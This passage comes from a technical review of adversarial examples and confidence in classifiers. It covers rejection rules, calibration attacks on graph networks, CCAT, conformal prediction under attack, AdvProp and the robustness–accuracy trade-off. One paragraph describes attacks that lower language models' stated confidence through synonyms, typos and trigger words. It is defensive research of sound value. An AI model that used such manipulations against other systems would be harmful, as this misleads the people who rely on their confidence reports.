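Rejection was practically useless for the ordinary network, even at the smallest budget. For the adversarially trained network, it worked well at a third of the training budget but poorly at the full budget, and the 99% threshold also rejected about a quarter of the clean images. The figures for the full budget are probably too low, because AutoAttack fools a network from the same group on about half of the images that the network classifies correctly when not attacked.

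Wu and colleagues also explain why adversarial training should help. If a wrong class has probability $p$, the true class has at most $1-p$, so the loss is at least $-\log(1-p)$. Suppose the average worst-case loss within the budget is $L$. By Markov's inequality, the share of images that an attacker can push into a wrong class with confidence $p$ or more is then at most

$$\frac{L}{-\log(1-p)}.$$

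With $L = 0.5$, this limit is 72% for a confidence of 0.5, 22% for 0.9 and 11% for 0.99. Training that lowers the worst-case loss therefore rules out very confident errors first and may leave many less confident ones. But the bound falls slowly as confidence rises, and calculating it requires the true worst-case loss, which an attack can only underestimate. For example, an attack in the same paper found errors with a confidence of at least 0.9 on only 26 of 300 random images. Wu and colleagues inferred from this that the true share was very likely below 19%, but their own stronger attack, the one in the table, found such errors on 29.7% of correctly classified images.

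They also tried to correct adversarial examples instead of rejecting them, by searching the neighbourhood of each input for the most confident prediction. At a budget of 0.01, 352 of 9,000 targeted attacks changed the label. The search restored the right answer in 94 of these cases and introduced a wrong one in 27 cases where the attack had failed.

Very strong attacks can leave the opposite trace, an unusually high logit, because logits keep rising after softmax confidence levels off near 1. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) propose flagging images whose top logit is far above the usual range for the predicted class. Their threshold is the 75th percentile of the logits of correctly classified training images, plus $k$ times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If these percentiles are 15 and 21, for example,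 $k = 3$ gives a threshold of 39. On a ResNet-50, the rule with $k = 3$ wrongly flagged only 0.009% of genuine ImageNet photographs. But an attacker who knows the rule can stop before the logit reaches the threshold and still get high confidence, since many genuine photographs get 99% confidence with ordinary logits.

Even when rejection works, it discards slightly altered images that the classifier could have got right. Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, use an error-correcting code to try to classify some of these images correctly. Each class gets a string of bits, and a separate network predicts each bit. If the predicted string is close enough to the string of some class, the system returns that class, and otherwise it rejects the input. With 16 networks, one such code can correct up to three wrong bits. But correction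 also makes the system less strict. With ten classes, a random 16-bit string would match a class 0.015% of the time without correction and 10.6% of the time with it.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can also change a classifier's confidence without changing its label. Suppose a bank's classifier labels an account fraudulent with 99% confidence, and the bank automatically blocks accounts above 95%. A fraudster who lowers the confidence to 60% gets a slow manual review instead. The label is still "fraudulent", so the bank would not detect the attack by measuring the classifier's accuracy.

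Researchers call these calibration attacks. If the classifier predicts class $k$, the two usual objectives are

$$\text{underconfidence: } \min\; p_k - \max_{j \neq k} p_j, \qquad \text{overconfidence: } \min\; 1 - p_k,$$

and in both cases $k$ must remain the predicted class. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, took these objectives from work on images and applied them to graph neural networks. Such a network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as bank accounts linked by transactions, from their own features and those of their neighbours. The attacker knows the whole model but may only add or remove links of the node under attack.

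The overconfidence attack worked easily, with confidences close to 1. The underconfidence attack often failed, for several reasons:

- Lowering the top probability moves the node towards a class boundary, so the attack can easily break its own rule that the label must stay the same. Raising the top probability moves the node away from the boundary.
- A link is either present or absent. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but a single link can carry a node from one side of the boundary to the other. Many attacks ended without any usable change, mainly on nodes with a confidence of around 0.55.
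- The objective aims at the wrong endpoint. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, it is satisfied once the first two classes tie at about 0.425, whereas the lowest possible confidence with four classes is 0.25.

Dang and colleagues therefore replaced the gap between the top two classes in the attack's objective with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, $\sum_k p_k \log(C p_k)$ for $C$ classes. Its derivatives with respect to the four probabilities in the example are 1.59, 1.47, 0.08 and −0.61. The new objective pushes the first two classes down almost equally hard, whereas the old one pushed the second class up, which could make it overtake the first. The new attack also avoids links that seem likely to flip the label, switches to a repair loss if the label flips, and keeps several candidate graphs at each step instead of one.

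In a test on 100 nodes, the gap objective with a standard gradient attack succeeded on 76 and lowered confidence by 0.29 on average. The improved attack succeeded on all 100 and lowered it by 0.36. Random changes to the links also succeeded on all 100 and lowered it by 0.24, so much of the damage doesn't require an optimized attack. The next table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of networks that the researchers had first calibrated with temperature scaling.

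| Dataset | No attack | Overconfidence | Underconfidence, gap objective | Underconfidence, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4.5% | 7.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| CoraML | 1.6% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 6.9% |
| PubMed | 5.5% | 6.2% | 7.4% | 13.5% |
| Citeseer | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |

On Citeseer, the overconfidence attack slightly improved calibration, probably because the network was already underconfident. Underconfidence attacks can also raise the calibration error of an accurate classifier more than overconfidence attacks can. If an attacker pushed every confidence to 1, the ECE would equal the error rate. If they pushed every confidence down to $1/C$, it would equal the accuracy minus $1/C$. For a classifier with ten classes and 90% accuracy, the ECE would be 10% in the first case and 80% in the second.

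Language models can state their confidence in words, for example by adding "80%" to an answer, and attackers can manipulate this too. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) reduced average stated confidence by up to 30% with synonyms, typing errors and added trigger words. The attacks often changed the answer as well, and most of the defences they tried had no effect or made things worse. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are now several generations old.

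### What adversarial training does to confidence

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) made the largest comparison, in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. They collected 71 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench leaderboard and trained a network of each design without adversarial training or extra data. They recorded both groups' confidence on clean images, PGD examples and Square Attack examples.

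The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were very confident whether they were right or wrong, and under PGD they were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The adversarially trained networks were less confident overall and kept a useful gap between right and wrong answers. The average ECE on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

| Networks | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
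| Adversarial training | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The figure of 0.67 for ordinary networks on clean images can't be a standard ECE, because a network that is right 95% of the time with confidences near 1 has an ECE of about 0.05. Grabinski and colleagues' formula contains an exponent, which might explain the figure, since a large exponent makes the worst bins dominate. Either way, the table is poor evidence about calibration on clean images, and Grabinski and colleagues say that adversarially trained networks are not always better calibrated on them.

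The paper's main claim, that adversarially trained networks are less overconfident, is narrower and better supported. Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the average confidence in wrong predictions, and underconfidence as the average shortfall from 1 in correct ones. Lowering all of a network's confidences therefore reduces overconfidence but increases underconfidence. On clean images, confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well in adversarially and normally trained networks. Adversarial training gave a clear advantage only under PGD, the kind of attack most of the adversarially trained networks had trained on.

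Ordinary and robust networks were also about equally good at recognising errors caused by the Square Attack. Grabinski and colleagues interpret this as a sign that adversarial training overfits to gradient attacks, but that conclusion is doubtful because they probably ran the Square Attack in a weak form. In their tests, ordinary networks often classified the Square Attack examples at least as accurately as robust networks did, whereas in other experiments the same attack fools ordinary networks almost every time.

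We might expect adversarially trained networks to be underconfident on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' network is right about twice as often on clean images as under AutoAttack. If its confidence matched its accuracy under attack and barely changed on clean images, which differ only slightly, it would be far too low there. Some robust networks behave like this, including two that Schwinn and colleagues tested. But adversarial training isn't always the cause of low confidence. Two robust networks in the 2022 comparison had unusually low confidence, and so did their ordinary counterparts, which suggests the networks' design is responsible. One design rescales its internal features to a fixed length, and the other combines three networks.

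### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the true class everywhere within the budget, and leaves its behaviour beyond the budget undetermined. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead train the network to become unsure as an image moves away from the original, and reject whatever it is unsure about. They hoped that the network would stay unsure beyond the budget and under other kinds of attack. Their method, CCAT, changes two steps of ordinary adversarial training:

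1. Half of each batch stays clean and keeps its correct labels.
2. For each image $x$ in the other half, the attack looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class, $\max_{k \neq y} p_k(x+\delta)$. Ordinary adversarial training only lowers the probability of the true class, which may produce an example that the threshold would reject anyway.
3. The label of the altered image is a mixture of the correct label and a uniform distribution over all $K$ classes. The correct label has the weight

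$$\lambda = \Bigl(1 - \min\bigl(1, \tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\bigr)\Bigr)^{10}.$$

4. The network trains on both halves with the cross-entropy.

With ten classes, the label assigns $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/10$ to the true class and $(1-\lambda)/10$ to every other class. For example, if the perturbation to an image of a dog reaches 10% of the budget, λ is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. The label then assigns 0.35 + 0.065 = 0.41 to "dog" and 0.065 to each of the other nine classes.

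| Perturbation, as a share of the budget | λ | True class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.065 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The label becomes nearly uniform well before the edge of the budget, which also eases a conflict between robustness and accuracy. Suppose the data consist of two points exactly ε apart, with different labels, and 30% of the data lie at the first. Ordinary adversarial training trains the classifier toward both labels at both points, so the best classifier under that loss misclassifies the rarer 30%. Stutz and colleagues prove that their method makes no errors in this case as long as λ at distance ε is below 0.43. Their formula sets λ to 0 at that distance.

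Allowing rejection requires a new definition of robust error. The usual one is the share of test images for which some perturbation within the budget causes a mistake. With a confidence threshold τ, and counting the clean image as one of its own versions, the new one is

$$\text{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\text{images with a wrong version whose confidence is at least } \tau}{\text{images with any version whose confidence is at least } \tau}.$$

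Suppose 950 of 1,000 images have some version within the budget that passes the threshold τ, and an attacker can make the network confidently misclassify 380 of them. The robust error is then 380/950, or 40%. When τ = 0, this is the usual robust error. Stutz and colleagues set τ so that 99% of correctly classified clean images pass. Confident mistakes on clean images still count, but the measure does not penalise a network for rejecting attacked images. A network that rejected every altered image would therefore have the same error under attack as on the clean images it accepts, although an attacker could still prevent it from answering.

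The next table gives robust errors on CIFAR-10, so lower is better. All the networks can reject inputs, and adversarial training used only L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.03. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the L0 norm counts the changed pixels. The frame attack can make any change within a border three pixels wide.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | TRADES | CCAT |
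|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.03 (used in training) | 100.0% | 62.7% | 43.5% | 68.4% |
| L-infinity, 0.06 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 81.0% | 92.4% |
| L2, 2 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| L1, 24 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 96.9% | 58.8% |
| L0, 10 | 84.7% | 74.4% | 36.9% | 23.0% |
| Frame | 96.7% | 78.7% | 72.1% | 66.1% |
| None, without rejection | 8.3% | 16.6% | 15.2% | 10.1% |

CCAT did worse than adversarial training on the attack it had trained on and much better on the L2, L1 and L0 attacks, while keeping most of the clean accuracy. The TRADES network had about ten times as many weights, so that column isn't a fair comparison. CCAT hardly helped against larger L-infinity changes on CIFAR-10, but it helped much more on MNIST. When the budget there rose from 0.3, the training value, to 0.4, the robust error of ordinary adversarial training rose from 1.7% to 100%, and that of CCAT from 7.4%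 to 11.9%.

These figures are the worst case over seven kinds of attack with many restarts. CCAT needed such thorough testing because single runs missed many of its errors. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the best single run reached an error of 23.6%, while all the runs together reached 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is harder to attack. But if new runs keep finding errors that the others missed, a better attack will probably find more.

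### Rectified confidence

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) later tested CCAT and did find more. It also proposes a different signal for rejection, starting from true confidence, the probability that the network gives the correct class. If a network's confidence is above 50%, its true confidence is above 50% when it is right and below 50% when it is wrong, because the probabilities add up to 1. Rejecting by true confidence would therefore work extremely well. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy on PGD examples from 53.6% to 88.8%, while rejecting by ordinary confidence raised it only to 57.2%.

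Computing the true confidence requires the correct label, which is unknown when the classifier is in use. Pang and colleagues train a small extra network to estimate it. This network outputs a number $A$ between 0 and 1, and the rectified confidence is the ordinary confidence times $A$. If the classifier assigns 0.7 to a wrong class and 0.2 to the true class, the ideal $A$ is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and the rectified confidence is 0.2. If the classifier is right, the ideal $A$ is 1.

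They prove that the two signals together separate right from wrong answers if $A$ is accurate enough. Suppose $A$ is always within 0.1 of its ideal value, and the system first rejects every input with a confidence of 0.556 or less. For a correct answer, $A$ is at least 0.9, so the rectified confidence is above 0.9 × 0.556 = 0.5. For a wrong answer with confidence $p$, the rectified confidence is at most $(1-p) + 0.1p$, which is below 0.5. In general, if $A$ can be off by up to $\xi/2$, the system must reject every input with a confidence of $1/(2-\xi)$ or less.

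The proof relies on the extra network, which an attacker can also try to fool, and checking the error in $A$ would again require the correct label. The measured gains are small. The table gives accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 inputs at a budget of 8/255, with a threshold that accepts at least 95% of correctly classified inputs. The multi-target attack targets different wrong classes in turn.

| Training | Rejection by | PGD, 100 steps | Multi-target attack |
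|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Confidence | 57.6% | 53.7% |
| TRADES | Rectified confidence | 58.5% | 54.8% |
| CCAT | Confidence | 51.7% | 34.2% |
| CCAT | Rectified confidence | 53.9% | 36.5% |

Rectified confidence added one or two points in each case. Under the multi-target attack, TRADES lost about 4 points and CCAT lost more than 17, so much of CCAT's apparent robustness came from its errors being hard to find. CCAT kept its advantage against larger perturbations, with 45.1% accuracy under PGD at 16/255 compared with 34.8% for standard adversarial training, although neither figure comes from an attack that maximises confidence.

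An attack that isn't designed to evade a rejection rule can make the rule look much more effective than it is. Under AutoAttack, a network with rectified confidence had an accuracy of 48.6% without rejection and 84.3% with it. Under PGD, its accuracy with rejection was only 58.2%. AutoAttack returns the clean image when it fails, and it isn't designed to make the network confident in its wrong answers when it succeeds, so its successes and failures are easy to tell apart.

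Pang and colleagues also attacked the classifier and the rejection rule together, using five objectives, and report that their method still beat the alternatives. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, fooling the classifier alone took an L2 change of 0.87, and fooling both the classifier and the rejection rule took 3.28. The second figure probably overstates the protection, because the attack had to reach a rectified confidence above the median of the training images. A real attacker only has to pass the rejection threshold, which is low enough that nearly all correctly classified images pass it.

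### Guarantees under attack

Tests like these can show that a confidence score fails, but not that it will hold up against the next attack. *CalCErt* tries to calculate a limit instead. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, as for the ECE, and bounds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin for every perturbation with an L2 norm of up to $R$:

$$\text{gap under attack} \;\le\; \text{gap on clean images} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2m}} + L R.$$

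Here $m$ is the number of images in the bin, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the confidence of any of them changes as the image changes. The square root allows for sampling error. With a clean gap of 0.04, 200 images, $L = 1$ and $R = 0.1$, the bound is 0.04 + 0.096 + 0.1, or about 0.24. It covers only images far enough from the edges of their bin that the perturbation can't move them out of it.

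The method works on any trained classifier whose gradients are available, but "certified" overstates what it guarantees. It estimates $L$ from the gradient at the clean image, where a softmax is almost flat if confidence is high. When only one other class is competitive, the slope of the confidence with respect to the margin is 0.0003 at a margin of 8 and 0.25 at a margin of 0, so the estimate can be hundreds of times too low for an attack that crosses the boundary. The sampling term also doesn't account for predictions that an attacker flips. If $L$ were a true upper limit, no label could change in bins above 50% confidence, but labels could still change in lower bins.

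In experiments on medical images with $R = 0.1$, the limit held in roughly 90% to 99% of bins when the test images resembled the calibration images. It was loose, typically differing from the measured gap by 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the test images came from a different distribution, which violates the method's assumption, the limit held much less often, in only 23% of bins for a ResNet-18 under PGD. The method limits miscalibration but does not guarantee correct predictions.

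Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, instead of relying on a single confidence. The developer records the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class of each image in a held-out calibration set, then finds the value that about 90% of these probabilities exceed. If this value is 0.2, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. The guarantee holds for any classifier, but it requires the calibration and test images to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An attacker who lowers the true class's probability to 0.1 on test images breaks this condition, and the sets for those images no longer contain the true class.

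In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) study the remedy of attacking the calibration images too. This lowers the cut-off, so the prediction sets grow and contain the true class more often. If the calibration and test images undergo the same attack at the same strength, they are exchangeable again and the usual guarantee returns. Since the defender rarely knows the strength in advance, Qian and Xing also study how far it can vary while the share of sets containing the true class stays within a tolerance, for example between 87% and 93%. They find that this holds over a range of attack strengths. A stronger attack on the calibration images moves this range upwards without widening it, so protecting against strong attacks makes the sets needlessly large when the attack is weak or absent.

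Qian and Xing's analysis assumes that perturbations are small, that probabilities change smoothly with the image, and that the attacker uses the method the defender calibrated against. In their experiments, both sides used one-step FGSM, and an attacker who switched to PGD with the same budget could push the true class's probability lower than the calibration had allowed for. Adversarial training helps by making the prediction sets smaller at the same target frequency. The proof of this result builds on Li and Li's theory of two-layer networks, so it covers artificial data, while the support for real images comes from experiments.

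## Do adversarial examples improve accuracy on ordinary data?

Adversarial examples can improve accuracy on ordinary data, but usually by a percentage point or less, and mainly when training data are scarce or when the network is large and the attack is weak. Training for robustness normally lowers accuracy on ordinary data, often by several points.

A developer who wants robustness has to train on perturbations as large as the ones attackers may use, but one who only wants better clean accuracy can choose whatever size helps most, even if that is too small to protect against any attack.

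Adversarial training needs new examples at every step. A simpler method is to attack a trained network once, add the resulting examples to the dataset with their correct labels, and train a new network on everything. The new network never trains on attacks against itself, which is a serious weakness for robustness but not necessarily for clean accuracy.

### MNIST and ImageNet gave opposite results

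*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that adversarial training reduced a maxout network's test error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. Half of the training loss came from clean images and half from FGSM versions, which were regenerated throughout training. The improvement amounts to ten fewer errors on 10,000 images, which could easily be chance. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, gives firmer evidence. Without adversarial training, it overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%. Adversarial training reduced this to an average of 0.78% over five runs.

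Kurakin and colleagues found that training on one-step least-likely examples slightly lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images, from 78.4% to 77.6% for one network and from 78.7% to 78.1% for a deeper one.

Adversarial training seems to act as a regulariser, which is anything that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. A regulariser narrows the gap between training error and test error but tends to raise the training error. Suppose a network has a training error of 0% and a test error of 10%. If a regulariser raises the training error to 2% and narrows the gap to 6 points, the test error falls to 8%. If the network starts at 20% and 22%, there is little gap to close, so raising the training error to 22% and halving the gap increases the test error to 23%.

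### Does regularisation explain the difference?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) ran the best test, varying only the amount of data, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They trained networks with and without adversarial training on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet. With few training images, adversarial training raised accuracy on ordinary images, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added images and eventually became a loss. One would expect this from a regulariser, since overfitting is worst when data are scarce.

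Other regularisers behave similarly. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) treats FGSM training as one of a family of penalties on how steeply the loss changes with the input. On MNIST, the L2 penalty from this family gave an error of 0.78%, compared with 0.84% for FGSM training. Ordinary data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images without any attack, also helps more on small datasets. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), the augmentation method RandAug raised clean accuracy by 9.4 points on CIFAR-100 but lowered it by 0.6 points on ImageNet.

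But when Kurakin and colleagues switched off dropout or label smoothing, two other regularisers, the clean accuracy of their adversarially trained networks fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points. If adversarial examples had regularised those networks too much, removing another regulariser should have raised accuracy, so something else probably contributed to the loss on ImageNet.

### AdvProp

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, blame batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each internal feature $v$ using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that feature over the current batch:

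$$\hat{v} = \frac{v - \mu}{\sigma}$$

When the network is in use, the layer normalizes with running averages of μ and σ from training. This works badly if the training batches mix two kinds of image. Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In an even mixture, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. A typical clean image then gets the value −0.71 instead of 0, and every later layer receives shifted inputs.

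Their method, AdvProp, gives the network a second set of batch-normalisation layers for adversarial images. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The developer takes a batch of clean images and attacks the network through the second set of layers.
2. The clean images pass through the main set and the adversarial images through the second set. The two share all other weights.
3. The developer adds the two losses and updates the weights.

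After training, the developer discards the second set, which adds only about 0.5% to the size of a large network.

Xie and colleagues tested this on EfficientNets, a family of ImageNet networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. They made the adversarial examples with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 1 to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives accuracy on unmodified images.

| Network | Ordinary training | Shared normalisation, ε = 4 | AdvProp, ε = 4 | AdvProp, best ε |
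|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| B6 | 84.2% | 84.5% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% | 85.2% |

With the best budget for each network, AdvProp raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 points on the five smallest EfficientNets and by 0.6 or 0.7 points on the three largest. All eight networks improved, though the gains on the small networks are doubtful individually because they are close to the sampling error for 50,000 test images, and Xie and colleagues chose the best of four budgets on the same images.

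Separate normalisation layers add little accuracy on ordinary images for large networks. B7 gained 0.6 points even with shared normalisation, and AdvProp added another 0.1. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the network's capacity and to an attack weaker than those in earlier ImageNet experiments, which had used budgets of up to 16. On distorted images, B7 still did clearly better with AdvProp than with shared normalisation.

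The results for ResNets, an older design, make a stronger case for separate layers:

| Network | Ordinary training | Change with shared normalisation | Change with AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | −1.8 | +0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 | +0.8 |

Over-regularisation alone doesn't explain why adversarial images lowered accuracy, because changing the normalisation turned a loss of 3.2 points into a gain. It still explains why the smallest network, which has the least spare capacity, did slightly worse with AdvProp at ε = 4 than with ordinary training.

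When Xie and colleagues ran clean test images through the second set of batch-normalisation layers, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on B0 and 1.9 on B7. The cause may be how each layer has learned to stretch and shift its output. *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites later work suggesting that keeping these learned settings separate matters more than keeping the means and standard deviations separate.

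### Was the AdvProp attack targeted?

The original AdvProp attack was probably targeted, although the paper gives the formula for an untargeted attack and never calls the attack targeted. Mei and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the AdvProp paper, say that they had to switch "from targeted attack to untargeted attack" for their faster version, so AdvProp as they re-ran it was targeted. Cihang Xie, AdvProp's lead author, had also led the work on feature denoising, which used random targets.

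The choice of attack doesn't seem to matter much for clean accuracy. On a ResNet-50, Mei and colleagues got 76.6% with one-step attacks on a fifth of the images before the switch and 76.5% with the final untargeted version, although they changed several other things at the same time. Xie and colleagues found that removing the random start, or even the limit on the size of the perturbation, changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

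### Adding examples once, in particle physics

Bechtle, Flek and colleagues tested the simpler method on simulated particle collisions in *Shapes are not enough* (March 2026). One of their networks uses 30 measured or derived quantities to separate events that produce a Higgs boson from background events. Because this network has only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks on it are the same.

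Their attack changes the quantities so that the network makes mistakes, while keeping the distribution of each quantity and the correlations between them almost the same across the whole dataset. They cut the training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000, trained a network, and attacked it once on those events. They then added the altered events, which at most doubled the dataset, and trained again from new random weights.

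The AUROC on clean test events improved in all ten runs, by about one percentage point on average. AUROC is the probability that the network scores a random Higgs event higher than a random background event, so this isn't a one-point gain in accuracy. Bechtle and colleagues also report an improvement on a second task, separating two kinds of particle jet, using a training set cut from about 280,000 examples to 70,000.

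Ten improvements out of ten are unlikely to be due to luck in training. But the comparison was only with the network trained on the reduced set. Randomly altered copies of the same events might also have helped, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the attack and how much from having extra data. It also doesn't show a benefit with the full dataset, which Bechtle and colleagues shrank because they expected little or no gain for a network that already had enough data. They predict larger gains on more complex tasks, but the attack works worst where data are scarcest because it needs many events to preserve the statistics.

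In an object detection experiment, *IPG* (2025) trained on equal amounts of clean images and images with adversarial patches, which are conspicuous printed patterns rather than faint changes. Accuracy on the clean images fell slightly.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

When the aim is robustness, the losses are much larger. Xie and colleagues put the usual cost at about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. Tsipras and colleagues argue that some loss can be unavoidable, even with unlimited data, and prove it for an artificial task with two classes:

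- One strong feature has the value +1 or −1 and agrees with the true class 95% of the time.
- Each of $d$ weak features follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +η for one class and −η for the other. With $d$ = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature says almost nothing, but their average gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the centre of each weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse. The weak features then indicate the wrong class, while the strong feature barely changes.

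Now consider inputs on which the strong feature and the weak ones disagree. On clean data, this happens 5% of the time, and the weak features are nearly always right. Under attack, it happens 95% of the time, and the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart, so it has to choose how often to follow the strong feature:

| How often it follows the strong feature | Best clean accuracy | Best robust accuracy |
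|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 100% | about 0% |
| 20% | 99% | 19% |
| 80% | 96% | 76% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, robust accuracy is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$. When $p = 0.95$, each point of clean accuracy lost raises this limit by 19 points.

The proof assumes that the strong feature is imperfect and that there is no other robust feature. This may not be true of photographs, since people recognise most of them correctly and don't notice small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. A network forced to give up those features would lose accuracy even if a perfect classifier existed.

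*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) attributes the trade-off to current training methods rather than to real data. It finds that images of different classes in common datasets are well separated, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on them. It also finds that adding dropout helps.

Training may not find a good classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of artificial tasks that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. An algorithm can easily learn to classify all clean inputs correctly, because one feature always identifies the class, but it needs much more data to learn to be robust. On this view, the trade-off in practice comes largely from a shortage of data. This seems the most plausible explanation for photographs, though neither result proves it.

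### Attempts to reduce the loss

According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), extra unlabelled images improve the available combinations of clean and robust accuracy. Other methods change the loss. TRADES, as *SORA* (2026) sets it out, trains on

$$J(x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards the network for classifying the clean image correctly. The second penalises any difference between its probabilities for the clean image and for the perturbed version, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

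The weight β sets the balance between accuracy on clean images and keeping predictions stable when images are perturbed. Suppose network A gives the true class 90% on a clean image and 60% on the perturbed version, while network B gives it 70% and 60%. With two classes and β = 6, the usual value on CIFAR-10, the losses are about 1.46 for A and 0.49 for B, so training favours B. With β = 0.5, they are about 0.22 and 0.37, so training favours A.

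In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) examine which training images cause the loss of clean accuracy. They selected images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack can flip with a tenth of the usual budget. Perturbing these borderline images less in training improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robust accuracy, whereas weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness. This is hard to reconcile with Ye, Wang and Bhandare's finding that borderline images are the best ones to attack, but the attack used to test that finding was probably weak.

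Wang and colleagues' method, RAAT, therefore uses a smaller budget for borderline images. It also makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping, turns each copy into an adversarial image, and blends the two. It then trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the same blend of its predictions for the two clean copies. Cons-AT, an earlier method, only trains the network to give similar predictions for the two adversarial images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255 as the test.

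| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% | 87.5% | 51.0% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% | 85.4% | 51.9% |
| Cons-AT | 83.4% | 47.7% | 86.9% | 50.8% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% | 87.5% | 51.8% |

RAAT matches or beats standard adversarial training in every column, but improves on it by at most 1.2 points. On the ResNet-18, its lead over Cons-AT is about as large as the variation between runs. Most of the loss in clean accuracy remains.

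*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports much higher clean accuracy from training one model on a range of perturbation budgets, with extra weight on a budget of zero (clean images). On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 92.1% accuracy on clean images and 43.5% under attack at 8/255, and a WideResNet-28-10 reached 94.2% and 48.3%. Clean accuracy was 7 to 9 points higher than with standard adversarial training in the table, and robustness was about 3 points lower. This comparison is rough because it combines separate experiments and assumes their attacks were equally strong. Doubling the weight on clean images added 0.4 to 0.7 points of clean accuracy, while robustness at 8/255 rose on one network and fell on the other.

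### When the gain is worth the cost

A $K$-step attack takes $K$ extra passes through the network for each image, and training on the resulting image takes one more. AdvProp with five steps therefore takes seven times as much computation as ordinary training. Mei and colleagues compared several versions on a ResNet-50. Corruption error measures mistakes on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded ImageNet photographs, so lower is better.

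| Training | Cost | Clean accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1× | 76.2% | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, five steps | 7× | 77.0% | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, one step | 3× | 77.5% | 54.3 |
| AdvProp, five steps, shortened | 1× | 66.8% | 66.2 |
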